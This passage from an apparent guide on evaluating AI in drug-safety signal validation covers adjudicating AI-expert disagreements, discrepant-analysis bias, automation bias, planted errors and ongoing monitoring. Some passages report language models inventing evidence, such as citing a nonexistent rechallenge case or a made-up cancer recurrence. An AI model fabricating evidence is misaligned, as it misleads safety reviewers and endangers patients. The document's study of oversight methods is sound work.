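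As in other historical tests, the AI must not receive reports that arrived after the expert's decision. The European reference set by Kefala and colleagues could supply the dates for a similar test on EU labels. A company's own decisions can also affect whether a label changes. If its reviewers close a drug-event pair, the company is less likely to apply for a label change, and the unchanged label then seems to confirm their decision.

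Other projects test the AI against drug labels without comparing it with experts. *A prediction model-based algorithm for computer-assisted database screening of adverse drug reactions*, from the Netherlands, compares its model's results with the official product information. A poster on the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Machine learning to predict safety signals using molecular similarity and disproportionality* describes a random forest that predicts label changes partly from the labels of chemically similar drugs. Such tests can show whether a model finds reactions that appear on the label, but not whether reviewers would have found them sooner.

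### Language models and regulators' archives

In *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance signal management*, Barbieri (2025) concludes that AI tools are available for every critical activity in signal management. Published comparisons with experts cover much less of this work. For language models, they mainly concern single case reports, and the results do not apply directly to whole signals. A model that misjudges timing in one report might still recognise a pattern across twelve reports, or it might repeat the same error in all of them.

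Language models could use some of the information that Bayer's model lacked, such as narratives and published studies of how a drug works.

The European Medicines Agency may have the material to test language models on whole signals. *AI in pharmacovigilance* (Pinheiro and Durand, 2024) describes experiments at the agency on automated adjudication of case reports and on prioritising signals using more than 25,000 past signal reviews, but gives no results. *EMA Unveils AI Tool That Improves Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection* (Slawther, 2025) reports that the agency presented an AI tool for signal detection at a conference in September 2025.

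In 2025, 2.7% of potential signals led to the PRAC. If the same share of the 25,000 reviews did, the archive would contain nearly 700 such decisions. Holding back 30% for testing, as Bayer did, would put about 200 of them in the test set. With an expected recall of 80%, that would be enough to estimate recall to within five or six percentage points.

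## Resolving disagreements

In Bayer's three-month live test, the model and the experts gave different answers on 21 of 133 alerts. The match rate counts all 21 against the model, although the expert may have been wrong about some of them and both answers may have been defensible on others. Finding out requires going back to the files, and a third person could review all 21 alerts in seven hours at 20 minutes each.

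Reviewing disagreements between the AI and the experts settles what happens to each disputed drug-event pair. It can also show how often the AI is wrong, but only if the team checks some of the pairs on which the AI and the experts agreed.

### A procedure in five steps

1. **Freeze both answers.** Before anybody compares them, the team saves each side's answer, its reason and the passages it relied on, along with the case file and the model version. Otherwise, an expert who hears that the AI disagreed may revise the answer, and a language model may give a different one on the next run.
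2. **Classify the disagreement.** A coordinator who does not judge the case compares the two reasons, notes why the sides seem to differ, and decides whether the difference matters.
3. **Send it to an adjudicator** who does not know which answer is the AI's.
4. **Record the outcome and its ground.** The possible outcomes are that one answer stands, that both are defensible, that neither is right, or that the file cannot settle the matter. The adjudicator adds a sentence on the evidence that decided it.
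5. **Decide what changes.** This may be the decision on the case, the annotation guide, the model or the expert reference.

For the second step, *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of blood cancer records, usefully separates disagreements that would change a patient's treatment from those in which one person made a harmless slip or the two worded the same answer differently. In signal validation, a disagreement is harmless when two reviewers close a drug-event pair for different reasons, but it always matters when one closes the pair and the other validates it.

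A language model's style often gives it away to the adjudicator even when the names are hidden, so the coordinator can rewrite both reasons in the same short form and vary their order. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), in which three people classified funding records as research or not, shuffled their earlier labels on every row so that no column belonged to one person. The team can also mix in disagreements between two experts, so that the adjudicator cannot assume one answer came from a model.

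A stricter method is to hide both answers from the adjudicator. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), an evaluation of AI-generated content, a third reviewer judged 201 disputed items without seeing the scores that the first two reviewers or an AI judge had given. Those scores could not influence the reviewer, but an adjudicator who works this way may overlook the fact that explains the dispute. A team can combine the two methods by having the adjudicator judge the file without seeing either answer, then read the reasons for both and give a final answer. The team keeps both of the adjudicator's judgements.

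The adjudicator needs the same file and cut-off date as the original assessors, as in the myeloma study. That study dropped items that the adjudicator could not answer either. A signal team should instead keep pairs that the adjudicator cannot resolve, as it does other contested pairs, and report them as unresolved.

### Why the two sides differ

Six causes cover most disagreements over velorine and pancreatitis:

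| Cause | Example | What usually changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A patient stopped velorine, but the report does not say whether the pain had already begun. The AI assumes that it had, and the expert assumes that it had not. | The case, once the reporter answers |
| Different convention | A start date is missing. The AI infers the timing from context, as GPT-5.2 did, and the experts treat it as unknown. | The guide and the AI's instructions |
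| Factual error | The expert overlooks that two of the twelve reports describe the same man. | The case and the reference |
| Invented evidence | The AI cites a patient who fell ill again after restarting velorine, but no report describes one. | The model or its instructions |
| Different threshold | Both sides see one strong case and eleven weak ones. The AI chooses "validate" and the expert "monitor". | The guide, if the team can agree on a threshold |
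| Information one side lacked | The expert remembers that a related drug caused pancreatitis, which the file does not mention. | The file, or nothing |

Counts of disagreements by cause are more useful than the total, because one new rule may remove 15 disagreements over a convention but will not prevent 15 different factual errors.

Reviewing disagreements can also reveal errors in the reference. *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* describes a language model that searched medical records for cancers that had come back. The researchers examined all 134 of its apparent false alarms and found that 38 were the model's own errors. A radiologist reviewed the other 96 and attributed 32 to limits of the study, although the model's reasoning had been accurate. The only remaining category was an error in the cancer registry, which would account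 for the other 64, nearly half of the apparent false alarms.

In two of the 134 cases, the model had invented a recurrence. In eight more, it had found a real event but given it the date of an unrelated note. CIOMS warns that a language model's inventions can be coherent and convincing, which makes errors like these easy to miss. The coordinator should therefore look up every passage that either side cites, because experts can also misremember, for instance by confusing two similar patients.

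Experts often know things that are not in the file. Ball and colleagues report that safety reviewers at the FDA gave this as one reason for their limited acceptance of AI in causality assessment, because the software could not take account of knowledge from outside the report. A disagreement caused by such knowledge reveals little about how well the AI weighs evidence. The team can add the missing fact to the file and ask the expert and the AI again, but it should count the new answers as a separate comparison.

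Many disagreements have more than one cause, and two coordinators may classify the same disagreement differently. Having a second person classify a sample shows how reliable the counts are.

### Ways of settling a disagreement

| Method | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer stands | Immediate, and it is clear who is responsible | Never reveals an expert's mistake |
| Third reader | Fairly quick, and can be blinded | One person's habits decide every dispute |
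| Panel | Combines different kinds of knowledge | Slow, and a confident member can sway the others |
| Escalation of every disagreement on a serious event | Puts extra time where an error would do most harm | Many reported events are serious, so the queue may be long |
| Follow-up with the reporter | Can supply the missing fact | May take weeks, and the reporter may not know or reply |

Letting the expert's answer stand is sensible for routine work because the expert is accountable for the decision. CIOMS wants safety staff to feel able to challenge an AI's output, but it also warns them about confirmation bias and asks them to accept that an unexpected output may be correct. *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* shows that deferring to the expert can hide the expert's errors. Software and laboratory technologists read the same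 culture plates for resistant bacteria, and the study treated the technologists' readings as true. When a supervisor or laboratory director reviewed the disputed images, they found that technologists had missed colonies on some plates.

A third reader suits most disputes over facts. Panels are better for disputes that keep recurring or that involve several kinds of expertise. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* describes how three dermatologists and an AI expert looked for the cause when a skin cancer system used in British hospitals missed a cancer. They considered whether the system should have assessed the lesion, whether the lesion looked unusual, and whether the AI had simply performed badly. Dermatologists alone might have struggled to recognise a technical fault.

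Follow-up with the reporter is the only method on the list that adds evidence, so it also changes the case being judged. Suppose the doctor replies that the patient's pain began two days before the first dose of velorine. The team should correct the case at once, but the original answers from the AI and the expert stay in the comparison because both judged the file without that fact.

### When one "yes" should keep a case open

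These methods treat both kinds of error alike, but missing a signal usually does more harm than an unnecessary review. Suppose the experts and the AI each judge 1,000 alerts, of which 30 are true signals. Each side finds 24 of them, and 21 are the same. The experts also wrongly send 20 pairs forward and the AI 50, with 10 in common. The team could use any of three rules:

| Rule for keeping a pair open | True signals kept | False leads kept |
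|---|---|---|
| Both sides must say yes | 21 | 10 |
| The expert's answer stands | 24 | 20 |
| Either side's "yes" is enough | 27 | 60 |

Compared with leaving the decision to the expert, accepting either side's "yes" keeps 43 more pairs open, three of which (7%) are true signals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that a disputed pair is a true signal, *C* the cost of another review and *M* the cost of missing a signal. Keeping the pair open pays if:

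*p* × *M* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *M*

If missing a signal is 50 times as bad as doing an extra review, the rule is justified when more than 2% of the extra pairs are signals, so it is justified at 7%. If the AI raised 400 false leads of its own instead of 40, fewer than 1% of the extra pairs would be signals, and the added review work would outweigh the benefit of the signals found. Reviewers would also get used to false alarms. In that case, the team could limit the rule to serious events.

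A pair can stay open without a full assessment. Closing it can require a third reader's agreement, or it can go to "monitor" with a fixed date for another look. If the AI's "yes" is based only on invented evidence, the third reader can close the pair after reading the file.

*Counting Under Disagreement* suggests that a case should be discussed even when only one reviewer says "yes". Its three readers met to discuss the 152 funding records on which they had disagreed. They settled on research for 61 of the 68 records that two readers had originally given that label, and for 46 of the 84 that only one had. A majority vote would have overruled the single reader on all 46. The readers could see their earlier labels and recorded no reasons, so it is unclear whether new arguments or one persuasive colleague changed their minds. Funding records are also much simpler than safety signals.

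The rule is meant for handling cases and is unsuitable for scoring the AI. An AI that flagged every drug-event pair would score well under it, because it would never cause a signal to be lost.

### Structured case-level examination

A team can resolve every disagreement and still not know what kinds of mistakes the AI makes. Noren and colleagues propose structured case-level examination, a planned review of individual cases, to complement performance statistics. CIOMS recommends a similar review of examples, covering false alarms, misses and correct answers.

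CIOMS illustrates the value of this with software that removes patients' names from reports. If the software leaves in a full name that follows "Mr", users may lose trust in it even if its recall is excellent, because the error looks easy to avoid. If it leaves in "AF", which could be somebody's initials or stand for atrial fibrillation (a heart rhythm disorder), even an expert might be unsure. Both errors affect recall and precision in the same way.

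For signal validation, the team could draw ten pairs at random from each of four groups: signals the AI found, signals it missed, false flags and correctly closed pairs. Drawing at random stops anyone from picking the most flattering or most embarrassing examples. For each pair, an experienced reviewer could answer these questions:

- Would a competent colleague have found this pair easy?
- Do the passages the AI cited support its answer?
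- Could the same mistake affect other drugs?

Suppose the AI missed six of 30 signals, a recall of 80%. That may be as good as anyone could expect if each of the six rested on three vague reports and the experts had also hesitated. It would be alarming if two of the six included patients who recovered after stopping the drug and fell ill again after restarting it.

Correct answers need the same attention. The AI may have found 24 signals only because similar drugs already carried the same warning, and so could fail on a new kind of reaction. If the organisation already uses another method, CIOMS suggests reviewing the cases the two methods classify differently to see where any improvement comes from.

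Ten cases per group are too few to estimate how common a mistake is, and people may remember one striking mistake better than a hundred sound decisions. The examination is best for finding problems, which the team can then count in a larger sample.

### Why checking only disagreements flatters the AI

Suppose the AI and the experts make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The AI is wrong on 60 and the experts on 80, including 30 on which both are wrong:

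| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 890 | 50 |
| AI wrong | 30 | 30 |

When the AI and the experts are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer. They therefore agree on 920 of the 1,000 decisions and disagree on 80. An adjudicator who is always right would find that the AI was wrong in 30 of the 80 disagreements. If the team then assumes that all 920 shared answers are correct, it will calculate an error rate of 3% for the AI, when the true rate is 6%. The experts' error rate will also appear lower than it is, at 5% instead of 8%.

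Adjudicating only the disagreements gives the correct difference in the number of errors, 20 fewer for the AI than for the experts, because shared errors cancel out. But it would suggest that the AI made 40% fewer errors (30 against 50), when it actually made 25% fewer (60 against 80).

In diagnostic testing, researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, supported an earlier demonstration that it could markedly inflate a test's measured performance. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, the precision of a new test rose from 71.0% to 84.3% after researchers retested only the disputed samples, although the test had not changed.

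The FDA's March 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* tells manufacturers not to use results altered in this way. In its example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, but both are wrong about seven of these. A perfect third test agrees with the new test in eight of the nine disagreements. Revising the results accordingly raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, so the new test appears to have made one error when it made eight, including the seven it shared with the older test.

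Revised agreement cannot be lower than the original figure, because a disputed result can become an agreed one but not the reverse. According to the guidance, even settling disagreements by coin toss would raise it. If a coin toss settled each of the 80 disagreements between the AI and the experts, about 40 would be decided in the AI's favour, and agreement would rise from 92% to 96%.

The original figures can also mislead. Counting every disagreement as an AI error gives an error rate of 8% in the example, which is too high because the experts caused some of the disagreements. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows that either figure may be closer to the truth. The original figure is off by two percentage points and the adjudicated one by three. If the AI and the experts had shared only 10 errors, the original figure would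 be 12% and the adjudicated one 5%, much closer to the true 6%. A team cannot tell which figure is closer without checking some of the decisions on which the AI and the experts agreed.

**Checking a sample of the agreed decisions.** Hawkins and colleagues credit this idea to a 1998 proposal by Meier and work out the statistics. In the example of 1,000 decisions, a random sample of 200 from the 920 agreed ones should contain six or seven shared errors. If the adjudicator finds seven, the calculation is:

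7 ÷ 200 × 920 = 32 shared errors

30 + 32 = 62 AI errors, or 6.2%

The 95% interval runs from about 4.5% to 9%, so the estimate is still rough but no longer biased towards the AI. Adjudicating 280 decisions instead of 1,000 takes the team about 93 hours instead of 333. In a numerical example by Hawkins and colleagues, 800 checks spread over agreed and disputed results gave the same precision as about 1,450 checks on a simple random sample.

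In signal validation, both sides will have closed nearly all the agreed pairs, and few of these will be signals that both missed. The team should sample agreed closures and agreed validations separately, and sample the closures by score. It should also mix agreed and disputed pairs in one queue and have the adjudicator judge each file before seeing any answers, because an adjudicator who knows that both sides agree will be reluctant to contradict them.

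A misleading narrative can lead an AI and an expert to the same wrong conclusion, so their agreement can hide an error. *Intelligent Framework for Adverse Drug Event Identification Using Large Language Models* compared three language models on patient records. All three got the same 15 records wrong, mostly by reporting a drug reaction that had not happened, for instance because they read a past reaction as a current one. Comparing the models' answers with each other would have missed all 15 errors.

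The example assumes an adjudicator who is never wrong. The FDA's guidance requires the method that settles disputes to be a true reference standard, meaning the best available way of establishing the facts, and warns that without one the results may be of little or no use for measuring performance. A third expert is not such a standard for a new safety signal, so the 6.2% would be an error rate only by that expert's judgement. The adjudicator may also not be independent. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens*, a review of ten studies of stomach infection tests, found that four had rechecked the disputed results, but with tests too closely related to the ones being compared. The same concern would apply to a senior reviewer who trained both assessors.

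Some studies still report the improved figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports better agreement on positive results after an investigation of 62 discrepancies, 34 of which remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* is a better example to follow, because it reports the findings from investigating disputed results but leaves the performance figures unchanged. A drug safety team can likewise report the original agreement, the outcome of adjudication and the estimate from the agreed sample separately.

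### Feeding adjudicated answers back into the model

Adjudicated disagreements are attractive training material because they show where the model and the experts differ. CIOMS lists retraining on recent or difficult examples among the remedies for a model whose performance has declined.

Adjudication improves the labels. In the example of 1,000 decisions, the experts originally got 80 wrong, and correcting the disagreements reduces that to 30. But the model makes the same 30 errors, so retraining on these labels would reinforce them. A retrained model could match the corrected labels on all 1,000 decisions and still be wrong on 30. The sample of 200 agreed decisions also helps here because it reveals some of the shared errors and may show what caused them.

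The model also learns the adjudicator's habits, so its agreement with that person will rise whether or not the habits are sound.

Disputed cases are harder than average and contain a different share of signals, so training on them alone would give the model a distorted picture of the work. The team should add ordinary cases in realistic proportions. It should also not treat a pair as a "validate" decision just because one side said yes and the pair was kept open. In the example of 1,000 alerts, 40 of the 43 pairs that stayed open only because of the AI were false leads. A model that learned to validate such pairs would raise more false alarms, and the rule would then keep those open too.

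Each stored answer should show whether it came from an expert working alone, an adjudicator who had not seen the AI's answer, or an adjudicator who had. Otherwise, unrecorded AI output can enter the reference for later models, which CIOMS calls a vicious circle.

The rule against testing a model on decisions it has learned from also applies to language models that have not been retrained. Adding an instruction to the prompt after reading 21 disagreements, or letting the model search the adjudicated cases, will raise its score on those cases. Developers can still use the old cases to check whether a change has broken something that used to work, but to measure improvement they need new drug-event pairs with expert answers they have not seen.

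## Checking a system that reviewers already rely on

In the specimen protocol, the experts decided without seeing the AI's answers. In routine use, they usually see them. The acceptance rate, which is the share of AI answers that reviewers leave unchanged, is then an unreliable measure of agreement, because a reviewer may accept an answer because it was already on the screen rather than because the evidence supports it.

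Suppose two companies each make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with an AI's help:

| | AI errors | Errors reviewers overruled | Correct answers reviewers overruled | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 20 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Second company | 100 | 15 | 5 | 90 |

At each company, reviewers overruled the AI 20 times, so both have an acceptance rate of 98%. Yet the second company made eleven times as many wrong decisions. Reviewers accepted 20% of the AI's wrong answers at the first company and 85% at the second. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a project on labelling eye images, calls this kind of measure the false-confirmation rate and recommends studying it wherever experts start from an AI's label.

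The comparison also depends on how people and software share the work. With a human in the loop, a person judges each alert, but the AI may have influenced that judgement. With a human on the loop, a person only monitors the system and doesn't judge most alerts, so the team has to commission some judgements for comparison. The European Commission's ethics guidelines, from which CIOMS takes these terms, add a third arrangement, human in command, in which people can decide whether and when to use the system.

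### How wrong advice changes expert decisions

Bayer's live phase could not measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. The controlled experiments described here come from outside pharmacovigilance, mostly from medical diagnosis. In the one closest to drug safety, cited in *Black Box Warning*, wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

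The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
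|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage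 points.

If the drop in scores came entirely from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points per case. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong answer was probably larger.

These tasks had known answers and took minutes. A signal reviewer has more material and more time, which should make errors easier to find, but a long file also makes it more tempting to accept the system's conclusion.

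### Why people miss rare errors

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. They knew the proportion in advance, so surprise cannot explain the misses.

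A majority vote did not help. If each of three people has a 48.9% chance of recognising a cancerous cell, the chance *p* that at least two do so is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 48.4%

This is slightly worse than one person alone. In the experiment, too, misses at 10% prevalence increased with the number of votes.

CIOMS warns that the effect makes very accurate AI systems harder to oversee. In signal validation, both signals and errors are rare. If 27 of 1,000 alerts were true signals, an AI with 80% recall would wrongly close five or six of them. Well over 99% of its closures would be right, so a reviewer checking them would get little practice at recognising the wrong ones.

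People also become less careful as a system improves. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes a search task in which a mock AI drew boxes around target letters. The more accurate the boxes were, the more often participants accepted a box around the wrong letter.

A better AI may still produce better decisions overall. Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 alerts and reviewers catch 60 of the errors, leaving 40. A new version is wrong on 20, and reviewers catch 6, leaving 14. At 20 minutes an alert, reviewers now spend about 56 hours for each error they catch, instead of less than six. The team might do more good by spending those hours on alerts where errors are more likely.

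### Keeping some decisions independent

**A blinded parallel sample** lets the team again compare the AI's answers with decisions reviewers made without seeing them. The team hides the AI's answers to a random share of alerts, say one in ten, until the reviewer has decided, as Bayer could have done. Suppose reviewers agree with the AI on 85% of the hidden alerts and 95% of the visible ones. Because the hidden alerts were chosen at random, the ten-point gap estimates how much seeing the AI's answers changes reviewers' decisions. It does not show whether those changes are improvements, so an adjudicator has to review a sample from both groups.

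This measures automation bias but prevents it only for the alerts where the system's answer is hidden. Reviewers' judgements in this sample may also be less independent of the system than they look. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes people who worked with biased advice and kept making the same kind of error without it. A reviewer who has spent a year with a system that treats high triglycerides as a reason to close a pair may close pairs for the same reason when the system's answer is hidden. At least some of the sample should therefore go to experienced reviewers who have not used the system.

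**Recording the human answer first** in every case is a common recommendation, on the theory that people who have already formed a view will resist bad advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to each classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

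Average accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. On the last ten recordings, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were less accurate (52%) than those who saw it first (65%). Their initial answers had not become less accurate, so they were changing correct answers to wrong ones. They also lost confidence in their own judgement before they lost trust in the AI.

The groups were small, and in the last block the sound and the on-screen picture came from different recordings, which may have confused people. The result is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it is a good reason not to rely on answering first as protection. Answering first is still useful for measurement, because the initial answers stayed as accurate as before while the final ones got worse. A team that records both answers can score the AI against the first and ask for a reason whenever a reviewer changes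 it.

Reviewers can also influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what a clinician tells a model can improve or worsen its advice. The study includes instructions for a model to analyse the case independently unless the clinician chooses to share an assessment first. In signal validation, the AI should likewise run before reviewers add their notes to the file.

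### Planted errors, warnings and rotation

**Planted errors** measure the false-confirmation rate directly. The team alters some AI answers, for example by changing "validate" to "close" on a pair with strong evidence, and counts how many of these errors reviewers catch. CIOMS suggests doing this in a training environment. In live work, the software would have to intercept each planted answer before it could affect a real decision.

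Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted errors, or 70%, and overrule 21 real errors in the same quarter. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 21 ÷ 0.70 = 30 real errors, and reviewers missed about nine. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 57% to 80%, so the number missed could be from about 5 to 16.

The estimate depends on how obvious the planted errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers altered some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A team that plants only glaring errors will overestimate how well its reviewers catch mistakes, so it should copy mistakes the AI has made.

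Planted errors may also improve vigilance by making errors less rare. The best evidence comes from a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, in which 290 people labelled images of blood cells on a crowdsourcing platform. One third of the images had known answers, and participants learned at once whether they had labelled these correctly. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the remaining images. When 20% of the known images were also cancerous, participants missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the remaining images. When half of the known images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

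Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses once the researchers combined several people's answers. In the groups where 20% of the known images were cancerous, the combined probabilities were systematically too low, so the researchers used the known images to correct them. Misses fell to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. A signal team could ask reviewers how likely a pair is to deserve full assessment and correct the answers in the same way. At the same ratio, though, 300 alerts would need 150 extra files with known answers, or 50 hours of work. Nobody knows whether an effect found with quick judgements of images carries over to case files.

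**Warnings attached to each answer** have some support from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Three of the six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without the warnings (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both warnings together, so either could be responsible for the difference. The traffic light would stay green for an error that all three models shared.

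**Rotating reviewers** has the weakest support, since none of these experiments tested it. The case for it is indirect. People who alternate between assisted and unassisted work keep practising their own judgement, and a newcomer may notice a habit that others have stopped seeing. But a newcomer may know less about the drug, and the least experienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead, so it makes more sense to rotate experienced reviewers than to bring in junior ones.

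### Testing experts and AI as a team

Evaluating an AI that helps reviewers takes a comparison of experts alone, the AI alone, and experts with the AI.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three medical trials showing that physicians working with AI do not necessarily do better than AI alone. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial on treatment decisions, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform the model alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but they again did not clearly outperform AI alone.

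For signal validation, four reviewers could each judge 300 drug-event pairs, half with the AI's answer and half without. The team would assign the halves so that two reviewers judged each pair with the AI and two without it. This takes 1,200 judgements, or 400 hours, and separates the AI's effect from differences between reviewers. The results might look like this:

| | AI right (240 pairs) | AI wrong (60 pairs) | All pairs |
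|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Experts alone | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Experts with AI | 95% | 35% | 83% |

Experts using the AI score highest overall, but they do far worse than unaided experts on the pairs the AI gets wrong. If most of the AI's errors are missed signals, the overall improvement could hide harm.

The same figures show when the arrangement would stop working. The AI adds 15 points when it is right and costs 30 when it is wrong. With *e* for the share of pairs on which the AI is wrong, experts do better with it than without it if:

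15 × (1 − *e*) > 30 × *e*, or *e* < 1/3

Reviewers also do better than the AI alone only if *e* is above 1/8, because below that they change more correct answers to wrong ones than they fix. Schlicker and colleagues propose these two comparisons as alternative criteria for successful oversight. The team should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than unaided people. Their participants did worse than the AI when it was 90% accurate, and worse than they would have done unaided once it was failing. The thresholds of 1/3 and 1/8 may not hold if the AI changes, because reviewers' behaviour, and so the figures used to calculate the thresholds, may change too.

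CIOMS found little experience of such studies in pharmacovigilance and gives several reasons. People differ in skill and in how they use a tool, so results from two or three reviewers may not apply to others. Historical signals cannot be used as test cases because reviewers would judge them with hindsight. Ordinary expert decisions also cannot serve as the correct answers if experts with AI are supposed to decide better than experts alone. A panel with more time and information could supply better answers, as could later outcomes for current alerts.

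### Monitoring and the level of human checking

Individual reviewers are poor at noticing when an AI becomes less reliable. In the heart-sound experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned the decline afterwards, and only 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked about changes. Somebody therefore needs to track the results across all reviewers.

CIOMS recommends setting performance measures and acceptable limits before deployment. If results fall outside those limits, the organisation can return to full human review until it has found and fixed the cause. In one CIOMS example, software that classifies case reports starts missing serious ones, so staff read every report it has called non-serious. The organisation can also retrain the model or, if repair costs too much, withdraw it.

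The team could use the blinded sample to decide when to order a full review. Suppose experts normally agree with the AI on 85% of alerts in this sample, and the team checks 50 a month, which takes about 17 hours. It orders a full review if experts disagree with the AI on 13 or more. If the AI hasn't changed, this would happen by chance in 3% of months, or about once every three years. If agreement fell to 70%, there would be a 78% chance of a full review in the first month. If it fell only to 78%, the chance would be about 30% a month, so the team should also look at totals over several months. Closed pairs need a separate check for missed signals.

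CIOMS expects heavy human checking at first and allows organisations to reduce its frequency, amount or depth as evidence accumulates. For signal validation, reasonable conditions would be:

- six months without a trigger
- a lower confidence limit for recall above the agreed minimum
- a satisfactory catch rate for planted errors
- no change to the system during that period

The team could start with low-risk groups, such as non-serious events already on the label, and keep the blinded sample permanently. A high acceptance rate should not count as a condition. According to CIOMS, a risk assessment must justify any major process without a human in or on the loop, and monitoring should continue even if the AI outperformed people in testing.

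### Repeated runs and revalidation

Because a generative model's answers can vary between runs, CIOMS treats stability as a measure of performance in its own right. A team can run a fixed set of 100 pairs five times and count how many receive more than one answer. If a model chooses "validate" 70% of the time and "close" 30% of the time for a borderline pair, the chance of seeing both answers in five runs is:

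1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵ = 83%

If the model gives one answer 95% of the time and the other 5%, five runs have only a 23% chance of including both answers, so they will miss much of the milder instability. Fixing the software's random seed can make the answers repeat, but it doesn't make the model more stable. The team should test the procedure it will use. If live decisions come from a single run, testing the majority answer of five runs will overstate the system's performance. Pairs with split answers are good candidates for expert review.

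When an organisation modifies a system, CIOMS recommends concentrating checks on whatever has changed:

| Change | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the model | New pairs with blinded expert answers, plus repeated runs |
| Prompt | A new rule for missing dates | Reports with and without missing dates |
| Terminology | A MedDRA update splits an event term | Pairs that use the old or new terms |
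| Data source | Reports start arriving from a patient app | A pilot sample from the app |
| Scope | A system for medicines takes on vaccines | A full new comparison, and perhaps a redesigned model |

Running a set of inputs with known correct outputs after every change quickly shows whether something has broken. Running the same set weekly also helps catch changes that a supplier has not announced.

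CIOMS suggests that the principles of predetermined change control plans, which regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom developed for medical devices that use machine learning, could also work in pharmacovigilance. In such a plan, the developer describes the intended changes, how it will test and introduce them, and their risks and benefits.

### What regulators require and what they advise

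Most of the binding rules predate AI, and pharmacovigilance systems must comply with existing law and good practice whether a person or a program does the work. The EU's AI Act is also binding, but CIOMS says a pharmacovigilance system's risk category will probably have to be assessed case by case, with legal advice where appropriate. Systems in the high-risk category must meet requirements on data quality, logging, documentation and human oversight. The Act also requires organisations to ensure that staff who use AI understand it sufficiently, as CIOMS described it in December 2025.

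The European Medicines Agency's reflection paper of September 2024 is advisory. According to CIOMS, the paper distinguishes systems with "high patient risk", which affect patients' safety, from those with "high regulatory impact", which substantially affect regulators' decisions. An AI that closes alerts without review could be both. Teams in the EU should check for the planned revision of the agency's signal management guideline.

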